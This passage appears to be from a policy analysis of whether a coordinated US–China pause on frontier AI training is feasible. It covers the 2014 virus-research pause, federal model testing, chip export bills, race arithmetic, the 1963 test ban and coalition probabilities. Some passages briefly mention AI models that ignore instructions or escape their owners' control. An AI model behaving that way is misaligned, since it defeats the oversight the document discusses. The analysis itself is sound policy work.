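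The pause was narrow from the start and soon became narrower. It covered work on natural strains only if the work was likely to strengthen them, and agencies could grant exceptions for urgent public-health or security needs. The National Institutes of Health identified 21 affected projects and later let ten continue. Virologists had complained that the rules restricted useful work, such as adapting the MERS virus to mice to test treatments.

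In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and replaced it with case-by-case review. An expert panel in the health department would examine proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens before an agency could fund them. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years, and critics complained that its definitions let too much research through. Stricter restrictions came in May 2025, when the executive order that reopened the screening framework also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work. A new White House policy followed in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said the policy rests partly on the principle that some categories of research are too risky to pursue.

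Biosecurity specialists do not oppose pauses on principle. Inglesby, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman and the Rutgers chemist Richard Ebright all belonged to the Cambridge Working Group and signed the screening letter of 2026. In 2014 they wanted a halt because the experiments themselves could create the pathogen. A finished AI model is several steps away from an outbreak, and a government can intervene at a later step. They might support a halt in training if they came to believe that the later checks would fail. A biological attack clearly aided by a frontier model would be strong evidence of that.

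The 2014 method would be hard to repeat with AI, however. The White House could stop the virus experiments within days because taxpayers were paying for them, but frontier developers pay for their own training runs, so the president has no grant to withhold.

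## What national-security groups want and where they stand on limits

The federal government can influence frontier AI companies, even though it can't stop a training run by withholding a grant. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy the companies' models, federal officials test them, and Congress decides where chipmakers may sell the hardware. These officials and legislators all talk about national security but want different things. Military and intelligence agencies want the most capable models, while many legislators mainly want to slow China down. Testers want to know what a model can do before criminals and foreign governments find out. Some strategists, mostly outside government, fear AI that no state controls. Few people in any of these groups have said publicly what they think of limits on American training.

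### Agencies that buy frontier models

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the security agencies to work with industry to give their staff broad access to the most advanced frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the systems the agencies adopt must also be reliable and controllable. Officials can cite this requirement to reject a model that ignores instructions, but not to stop its developer from training another.

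No defence or intelligence agency appears to have taken a public position on a training cap, though agencies waiting for newer models have an obvious reason to dislike a pause. The nearest evidence is from early 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The dispute concerned the use of finished models rather than training, but it suggests that the department's leaders resent limits set by a supplier. They might react differently to a limit that the president had negotiated and that also bound China.

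Security officials will have a large say in the administration's next advice on AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the new task force, and that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is a vice-chair. The task force's report, due within 120 days, is to cover standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The reported charter also raises the question of whether laboratories should have to report security breaches to the government. Such a requirement would keep the government better informed but would not limit training.

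### What a developer submits for testing

Two federal bodies do most of the testing. One is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. That May, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its earlier partnerships, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

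Developers often give the centre a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't find out whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent if it refuses to discuss the subject. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing, and some of the work happens on classified systems.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent chemistry test with 600 questions about processes that could produce either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale AI, which built the test with the centre, tried it on roughly 30 frontier models. They typically got half the answers right, and the best got about two-thirds. Models also tended to answer questions that they had identified as dual-use. A regulator would need to know both how capable the models are and whether they answer dual-use questions, since the two problems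 call for different remedies.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, leads a separate process limited to cyber capabilities. Trump created the process by executive order on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

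The 30 days were a compromise. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off the first signing because he did not want to slow innovation. Even 90 days would have delayed only a model's release, since a company can train its next model while officials examine the last one.

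Outsiders can't easily judge the results. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but kept it confidential, and neither officials nor companies have to publish their findings or say who took part, though Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process productive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both writes the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't take money from AI developers, check the work.

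### Whether officials can stop a release or a training run

The June order gives them no power to do either. Participation is voluntary, and a clause bars using the order's section on frontier models to require a licence to develop or release a model. The clause doesn't prevent Congress from requiring a licence, or the president from relying on another law to do so.

A White House request can carry more weight than the text suggests. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the administration asked both companies in September to keep new models from British testers until American officials had finished with them. Neither company confirmed this, but a senior US official told Politico that it was the policy for every new frontier model. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that companies may come to treat the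 voluntary review as if it were compulsory.

In the one reported case of a firmer intervention, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, which doesn't identify the legal authority. If a similar order survived a court challenge, the government could probably keep a dangerous model off the market without a new statute. But halting a training run would go much further than suspending access to a finished model, and no federal tester is known to have halted one.

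The Commerce centre would struggle to police training in its current state. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report. The administration dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor left after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) cites two former officials who said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could suppress unwelcome findings, while others hope the connection will bring funding.

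Amodei wants this centre to decide when a model has become too capable for its safeguards. Its officials have taken no known position on that proposal or on training caps in general. A pause based on capability thresholds would still depend on them, because somebody would have to measure models' capabilities.

### The three chip bills

Legislators who want to slow China have made more progress than anyone seeking to limit American training. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed sources, that by 4 December 2026 negotiators from both parties had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. None was law yet. The final text was due within days, and both chambers then had to pass it and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

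| Bill | Main effect | Change during drafting |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, and limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad | Originally let Congress review certain export licences for 30 days |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | None reported |
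| MATCH Act | Restricts China's access to chipmaking machines, including those from allied countries | Suppliers may service machines already in China with a US permit |

The length of the sales ban is unclear. Eastland puts it at 18 months or more, but a few days earlier Lau and colleagues described an updated version as permanent. The difference matters if the ban is meant to support a long pause.

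A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the defence bill. Nvidia has since lost much of its influence. In late October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials regarded Alice Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. She is a former executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned, but under pressure from Trump the board reinstated him 11 days later. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he denies giving her sensitive information and says he doesn't believe she was a spy.

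On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that the committee has also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he doesn't appear on 17 December. The testimony can't explain the deal on the bills, because the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved the deal shortly before the hearing began. The scandal probably helped, but the AI Overwatch Act already had strong support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

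The scandal also weakened an industry group's objection that chip tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia, a member of the group, announced that it would require some overseas customers to use its own software, which can show US auditors where the chips are. Tracking would also be useful for a pause, because inspectors would need a register of chips.

None of these bills would limit a training run in the United States. Their supporters talk mainly about protecting the American lead, and the Senate committee called its hearing "Protecting America's AI Advantage". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that Nvidia had endangered that lead, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Legislators who judge AI policy by whether it protects the lead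 have a reason to distrust a cap on training, but few have been asked about one. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills, but she told the hearing that Huang's conduct showed why Congress must regulate technology companies at home, the Associated Press reports.

### Would a US cap hand the lead to China?

The main security argument against a cap is that American developers would stop while Chinese developers carried on, and China would then own the most powerful technology in the world. Trump has applied the same reasoning to data centres, saying that "China could not be happier" about American opposition to them. The argument is persuasive only if Chinese developers are close behind, have enough chips to keep going, and can make progress without learning from American models. It also assumes that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the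 cap is meant to reduce.

Chinese developers are fairly close behind American ones. ChinaTalk estimated the gap at 6 to 7 months, and Diario TI reports that Amodei thinks American models are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead. Both figures are uncertain. American companies keep some of their best models private, which would make the true gap larger. A model trained on another model's answers may also do better on familiar tests than on new work, so its test scores can overstate its ability.

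Let L be the American lead in months, and f the speed of Chinese progress during an American halt as a share of its normal speed. Chinese developers then reach the halted frontier after

L / f months

| Chinese progress during the halt | Time to catch up from 6 months behind | Time to catch up from 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 6 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 8 months | 16 months |
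| Half speed | 12 months | 24 months |

A six-week delay like Anthropic's would therefore use up only part of the lead. A ten-year halt by the United States alone would lose the lead on any of these assumptions. The race argument is much stronger against a long unilateral cap than against a short one.

China's access to chips depends partly on American decisions. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

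Training GPT-6 Astra took about 500,000 chip-months, going by the middle of Fithian's range. If an H200 did a third of the work of a chip in that cluster, Tencent's allocation could match the run in ten months. Allowing such sales seems inconsistent with the administration's fear of a Chinese lead, which led it to reject any cap. Huang and some officials have argued that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but the same chips would help those developers catch up during a pause.

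Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for many of the data centres involved, and Nvidia suspended shipments to South-East Asia in response, according to Diario TI. Smuggling is harder to assess because nobody has a reliable count. Huang blamed the long supply chain, in which the culprit may be several buyers removed from Nvidia.

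Chinese developers learn from American work. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed one to the public. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its accusation doesn't establish how much the data helped them. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit Chinese firms.

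Lifland and colleagues use this dependence to answer the race argument. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less valuable methods to steal. But the benefit would come late if American companies simply stopped training, because a follower six months behind could keep copying their existing models at nearly full speed until it had almost caught up.

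Suppose the United States halts for two years. Chinese developers catch up in six months at normal speed, then continue at half speed. They end the halt nine months of normal progress ahead, whereas they would be 18 months ahead if they had never needed American models. The United States would probably resume before China got nine months ahead. Slowing American laboratories therefore does more to limit China's potential lead than to keep China behind. American companies could improve the odds by restricting access to their strongest existing models, but they would lose revenue.

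### Using export controls to buy time

Export controls could make an American pause last longer by reducing f. If they slowed Chinese developers from three-quarters of normal speed to half, a six-month lead would last 12 months instead of eight. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a secure lead would give the United States room to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Amodei now argues that the country has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He supports all three chip bills, and Mowshowitz, who is usually more critical of him, agrees.

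The controls would take time to have much effect. They don't remove chips already in China, and better methods let developers do more with the chips they have. The MATCH Act begins with a period of negotiation with allies, whose companies make the most important machines. The controls would also give China a stronger incentive to build its own supply chain. If it succeeded, both countries would lose the bottleneck that makes a verified pause practical.

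If the United States tightened export controls and then offered a mutual pause, Chinese leaders might also see this as an attempt to lock in American superiority. That would make an agreement harder, although controls can also be traded for concessions. Sanders and Casar's pause bill includes export controls, so the two policies can be combined. But most legislators who voted for controls to extend the American lead would have to be persuaded separately to give up any of that lead for a pause.

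### Strategists who fear uncontrolled AI

A smaller group of security specialists worries about AI that escapes its owners' control or upsets the balance between nuclear powers. At least one of their proposals would cap the computing power used in training on national-security grounds. In *Defense in Depth* (2024), a report commissioned by the State Department, Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall of Gladstone AI recommended that Congress make it illegal to train models above a certain amount of computing power without permission. A new agency would set the limit, for example just above the level used to train GPT-4. The report did not represent the government's views, and Congress did not adopt the idea.

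In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject a moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the same capabilities that would trigger a halt and that neither side could confirm the other had stopped. They expect states to deter each other instead, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival about to gain decisive superiority through AI would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating as far as strikes on data centres if these failed. They expect this threat to keep both states from seeking such superiority.

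Deterrence of this kind could restrain both countries without a treaty, but it would not be a coordinated pause, because neither government would have made a commitment. It also requires each country to distinguish a rival's bid for superiority from an ordinary training run. If a country watched ten ordinary large runs a year and had an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a bid for superiority, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent a year. The policy would be safer if each side let the other see more of its training runs, and a negotiated limit would need the same openness.

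Others have favoured negotiation from the start, including Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that Washington and Beijing should begin talks before the technology went further. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one narrow limit, affirming that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was easier to accept than a training pause would be, because neither government wanted to hand that decision to AI, whereas both want better models.

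| Group | Main instruments | Stated view on limiting US training |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Contracts, security rules, advice to the president | No known position |
| Legislators focused on China | Export laws, the defence bill, subpoenas | Mostly none; many put the American lead first |
| Government testers | Voluntary evaluations and classified benchmarks | No known position |
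| Strategists who fear uncontrolled AI | Reports and advice | Divided: Gladstone AI proposed a cap, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer deterrence |

### What the Joint Chiefs wanted in 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty shows how a national-security establishment can come to accept a limit on a technology it values. By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests was reaching milk and children's teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of explosions for which it had clearly prepared. After that, American commanders were wary of any halt that left them unprepared.

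President Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Monitors could detect explosions in the air from a distance but could not easily tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans insisted on inspections. They asked for seven a year, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. In the summer of 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

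The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests but supported a limited one on four conditions, which they called safeguards. An AI pause might attract similar demands.

| The Joint Chiefs' condition | Possible equivalent in an AI pause |
|---|---|
| An aggressive programme of underground tests | Continued training of military models |
| Strong nuclear laboratories | Continued funding for AI research |
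| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly | Chips and power kept ready for a large training run |
| Better detection of Soviet violations | Better ways to count chips and find secret runs |

Kennedy promised the Senate in writing that he would meet these conditions. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, still testified that he would probably have opposed the test ban treaty if the government had not already signed it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, used the arms race as an argument for the treaty. He said the United States knew more about underground testing, so limiting both countries to it would slow the Soviets and prolong the American advantage.

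The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. It needed 66 votes, so it would have failed if 15 supporters had voted no. Determined opposition from the Joint Chiefs might well have changed that many votes. Their conditions gave doubtful senators a reason to vote for the treaty.

The arms race continued because the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after 1963, nearly all of them underground, and the laboratories kept designing new warheads. The three governments did not sign a treaty banning underground tests of every size until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it three years later. France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. But the 1963 treaty greatly reduced the fallout that had frightened the public.

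An AI pause could include some of the same conditions without being weakened much. Keeping chips ready to resume training would reassure commanders, and better detection would help any agreement. An exemption for military AI training would be far more damaging. Exempting underground nuclear tests still dealt with the main public danger, because testing underground kept most of the radioactive material out of the air. Moving a training run to a military site might protect the model from theft, but it would not make the model any easier to control.

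## How the mix of supporters changes the odds

Most labour, biosecurity and national-security groups put their political effort into measures other than a training cap. The table shows where the main groups stand on five measures. A dash means a group has no known position.

| Group | Workplace rules | Synthesis screening | Pre-release testing | Data-centre moratorium | Training cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
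| Electricians, plumbers | – | – | – | Oppose | – |
| AFL-CIO, Teamsters | Support | – | – | – | – |
| Nurses | Support | – | – | Support | – |
| University professors, flight attendants | – | – | – | Support | – |
| Teachers | Support | – | – | – | – |
| Biosecurity organisations | – | Support | Some support | – | – |
| DNA companies | – | Support | – | – | – |
| Security agencies, federal testers | – | – | Run voluntary tests | – | – |
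| Legislators focused on China | – | Some support | – | – | Divided |
| Strategists who fear uncontrolled AI | – | – | – | – | Divided |

The entry for teachers was hard to decide. Their union signed a call to ban superintelligence, which is not quite a training cap, and its president, Randi Weingarten, gave a rule on use as an example of the kind of solution she had in mind. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that she pointed to an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training and gives teachers more information about the technology.

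Two prominent legislators focused on China have taken opposite sides. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House until January, backs tighter chip controls but told CNN in September that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (KPCW, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026).

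No measure in the table has backing from all three coalitions, which supports the common claim that they want different things. But the ten groups' positions don't support the claim that the coalitions oppose training caps. Eight groups are silent on a cap, two are divided, and none opposes one.

This is less encouraging for supporters of a pause than it may sound, because groups can easily stay silent while no cap is close to a vote. If a serious bill reached the Senate floor, members and donors would press each group to take a side. The construction unions would probably oppose the bill, and other groups might support it. The table therefore probably understates both the opposition and the support a real bill would meet.

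### From a US law to a working pause

A pause that binds both the United States and China takes three steps. The United States has to adopt a limit, China has to match it, and enforcement has to work well enough that neither side secretly resumes. Let a be the probability that the United States adopts a limit, m the probability that China matches it if the United States does, and e the probability that enforcement works if both have acted. Then

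P(working pause in both countries) = a × m × e

Every probability that follows is illustrative. The numbers show how the steps interact and are not forecasts.

If a is 10 per cent, m is 30 per cent and e is 50 per cent, the chance of a working pause in both countries is 1.5 per cent. A US law counts as a coordinated pause even without China, so the chance of a pause in this broader sense is higher. It would be 8 per cent if domestic enforcement had an 80 per cent chance of working. The two governments could also agree first and ask Congress afterwards, but all three steps would still have to succeed.

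Different allies affect different steps toward a pause. Unions could change the chance of adoption because they influence Democratic votes, but they have little to do with how inspectors count chips. Security agencies could affect both adoption and enforcement, because senators listen to them and the agencies would probably do much of the checking. No American group has much direct influence on Beijing, although the terms an ally demands can make a limit easier or harder for China to match.

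### Calm years and crisis years

Multiplying separate estimates for each step gives the wrong overall probability if the same events affect several steps. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the coming years are calm and a 20 per cent chance of a serious AI crisis.

| Illustrative probability | Calm | Crisis | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States adopts a limit | 2% | 40% | 9.6% |
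| China matches it | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Both happen | 0.2% | 20% | 4.2% |

The chance that the United States adopts a limit and China matches it is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 4.2 per cent. Multiplying the two averages gives 9.6% × 18%, or about 1.7 per cent, which is less than half the correct figure. This is too low because the average for China includes all the calm years, when the United States would hardly ever adopt a limit for China to match. If the United States does adopt one, there is an 83 per cent chance that it is because of a crisis, so the chance that China matches it is about 43 per cent instead of 18.

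With two possible states of the world, the size of the error is

p × (1 − p) × (difference in adoption) × (difference in matching)

where p is the chance of a crisis. Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.38 × 0.40, or 2.4 percentage points. If a crisis changed only one country's behaviour, one of the differences would be zero and multiplying the averages would be fine.

Nearly all of the 4.2 per cent comes from the crisis. Doubling the chance of adoption in calm years, from 2 to 4 per cent, would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the total, while raising the chance of adoption in a crisis from 40 to 50 per cent would add one percentage point. A coalition that can't pass a bill in an ordinary year may therefore still matter a great deal if it has a bill drafted and votes lined up when something goes wrong. Scientists, for example, were already asking for a halt to some virus research when laboratory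 accidents led to the 2014 pause.

Some preparation of this kind has begun. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. The caucus has more than two dozen members and plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. Its members also want to preserve American leadership in AI, so they may respond to a malfunction by asking for something milder than a halt.

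Enforcement could be less effective in a crisis, since governments would be rushing to set it up. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of working if the two countries adopt a limit in calm years but only 25 per cent in a crisis. The chance of a working pause is then about 1.1 per cent. Multiplying the 4.2 per cent by the average chance that enforcement works, 53 per cent, would give 2.2 per cent, which is twice as high. Using averages can make the estimate too high or too low, and calculating each scenario separately before adding the results avoids this error.

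The odds also depend on the kind of crisis. An accident at an American company might persuade both governments to stop, while an attack that looked Chinese might persuade Congress to speed up. If half of the crises were of the second kind, and those had a 10 per cent chance of adoption and a 5 per cent chance of matching, the overall chance of both happening would fall from 4.2 to 2.2 per cent. Attribution would be especially important in the first days. During the November outages, people quickly blamed an AI attack without any evidence of one.

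### When a narrower law helps a cap and when it replaces one

A narrower law can substitute for a cap, but it can also give the government powers, staff or information that would help a later cap work. In a simplified hypothetical that leaves out China, a cap has a 10 per cent chance of adoption and, if Congress adopts it, a 30 per cent chance of working.

| Illustrative case | Chance of adopting a cap | Chance that it works | Chance of a working cap |
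|---|---|---|---|
| No narrower law | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| A screening or testing law that helps enforcement a lot | 6% | 60% | 3.6% |
| A law that helps enforcement only a little | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| A law that helps enforcement a lot but satisfies more supporters | 4% | 60% | 2.4% |

A law that cuts the chance of adoption from 10 to 6 per cent helps only if it raises the cap's chance of working to more than 50 per cent. In general, effectiveness has to rise by a larger proportion than support falls.

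Synthesis screening would probably do little to help enforce a cap, since the people who check DNA orders would not learn how to find a hidden training run. But it may not draw much support away from a cap either, because the groups that want screening have not been campaigning for a cap. If screening reduced the chance of adopting a cap only from 10 to 9.5 per cent, a working cap would become very slightly less likely, and the country's DNA sales would be safer. Supporters of a pause therefore have little reason to oppose a screening law.

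Testing is different because a regulator with regular access to models would already have much of what a capability threshold requires. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, goes further. According to Crowell & Moring, it would give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", which could include stopping a training run. But it would be hard to show that a half-trained model posed an imminent danger, and an order against one company would not bind its rivals, so a coordinated pause would require several orders at once.

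Making the bill a better basis for a future cap might lose it votes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. If the stronger bill fails because it has no Republican author, it may do less for a future cap than a weaker bill that passes.

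The case for accepting a narrower law is strongest if a cap can't pass soon anyway. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI bill has to survive Trump's veto, so Congress should pass light-touch rules that deal with the main concerns instead of heavy regulation. Someone who wants a pause could accept the same law as a step towards stricter rules. If a cap has almost no chance before January 2029, the narrower law would lose it little support in the meantime, and a new agency would have up to two years to hire staff and learn how training works. The danger is that a crisis comes sooner and legislators respond that they have already dealt with AI.

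The less preparation a cap needs, the weaker the case for narrower laws that can make a cap less likely to be adopted. Lifland and colleagues believe that the government could already make companies slow down with almost no further preparation, although preparing would make the slowdown more effective and cheaper. Suppose they are right, and a cap adopted today would have a 50 per cent chance of working instead of 30. If a testing law raised that chance to 60 per cent but cut the chance of adoption from 10 to 6 per cent, the chance of a working cap would fall from 5.0 to 3.6 per cent.

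The partial test ban of 1963 probably both eased the public pressure for a complete ban and gave the governments some practice in keeping an agreement. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House was due to vote on in September, may be a present-day substitute for data-centre moratoria. It is meant to shield households from higher electricity prices, so a family that opposed one data centre because it was worried about its bills would have less reason to oppose the next.

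### Bootleggers and Baptists

People can support the same law for very different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), named after two groups that benefited from or believed in bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the legal shops were shut. The two groups didn't have to meet, because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law and the bootleggers had money to spend on supporting it.

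The bootleggers also cared about the form of the law, because they benefited from a ban on Sunday sales but would have been ruined by a law that stopped people drinking. Yandle saw something similar in air-pollution policy. In 1977 environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal from the eastern United States both supported stricter rules for new power stations. A plain limit on emissions would have let the stations switch to cleaner western coal. The rules instead pushed them to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned clean coal. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that this cost billions of dollars more than necessary and could make the air in some places dirtier. The law suited the miners, whose union was on the winning side, better than it suited the environmentalists.

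Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his account, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and chief executives who would gain from rules that keep out start-ups are the bootleggers. Andreessen has his own stake in this, as an investor in start-ups and a backer of Leading the Future, but the worry is reasonable. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and 15 of them described companies influencing which subjects policymakers work on. The interviews show what experts think is happening, but not how much this influence has changed any law.

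A rule can be good even if some of its supporters have a commercial motive. Compulsory DNA screening would help responsible suppliers, but it would also protect the public. Whether a rule would restrict the company asking for it is a better test than whether the company would profit. A developer gives something up if it supports a threshold that would stop its own next training run, but behaves like a bootlegger if the threshold would stop only smaller rivals. The test is hard to apply to proposals that leave their thresholds open, as Amodei's does.

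### The Pro-Human Assembly

The broadest alliance on AI so far met in Washington on 15 September 2026, at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly. Nearly 300 people attended. Steve Bannon, the nationalist strategist and former Trump adviser, spoke directly after Sanders. The programme also included Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the archbishop of San Francisco, several labour leaders, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety.

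The speakers agreed that AI needs stronger safeguards and that technology companies have too much power, but they agreed on little about what to do. They differed most over China. Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty pausing advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). KPCW reports that he would also remove all Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories. It is hard to see how a government could do everything Bannon asked for and still get Beijing to accept inspections.

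Sanders's spokesperson said that the two men were not coordinating, even on the day, and did not want to appear side by side (Il Foglio, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”*, 2026). Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers didn't coordinate either, but they wanted the same law.

There is some evidence that the alliance can last. Bannon and the teachers' union both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March and were still involved six months later. But the Sanders–Casar bill, which came out eight days after the Assembly, was a harder test, and the Alliance for Secure AI didn't endorse it despite having signed the declaration. The alliance also depends heavily on one organisation. The Future of Life Institute helped coordinate the declaration, organised the Assembly, and in early 2026 ran an $8 million advertising campaign in five states, Dawn reports. Nobody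 knows how much of the alliance would remain if the institute stopped paying for its events.

Such alliances have done better at blocking laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. Blackburn had negotiated a compromise but abandoned it after child-safety advocates and others objected. Senators who cared about children, musicians, states' rights or catastrophic risk could all vote to delete the provision. To pass a pause, they would have to agree on what to pause, for how long, and whether to wait for China.

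Little political science deals with AI coalitions, so the evidence here comes from research on other subjects. In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), Geoffrey Lorenz examined thousands of bills and found that congressional committees were more likely to take one up if its supporters represented many different kinds of interest. The number of groups and the size of their campaign contributions seemed to matter much less. If this applies to AI, support from an archbishop and a union could do more to get a pause bill a hearing than support from another ten safety organisations. Even with a hearing, the bill could still be far from the 60 votes it would need in the Senate.

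Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas found a less encouraging pattern in *Party in the Street* (2015), a study of the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Many Democrats left the movement after Barack Obama was elected president, even though both wars continued. Some Democrats who now demand limits on AI may similarly lose interest after their party takes over Congress, particularly if it passes an AI bill, even a weak one. Opposition to Trump, who will still be president, may keep more Democrats active than in 2009, but it could also drive Republicans away from the cause.

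### Four possible coalitions

The form a limit takes is likely to depend on who supports it. In the table, security groups include biosecurity organisations, which work with many of the same legislators. The entries are judgements because no pause bill has had a recorded vote in either chamber.

| Coalition | Votes it could gain | Votes it could lose | Likely form of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates and labour | Democrats close to unions, a few populist Republicans | Democrats close to construction unions, business-minded Republicans | A pause tied to data centres and job protection |
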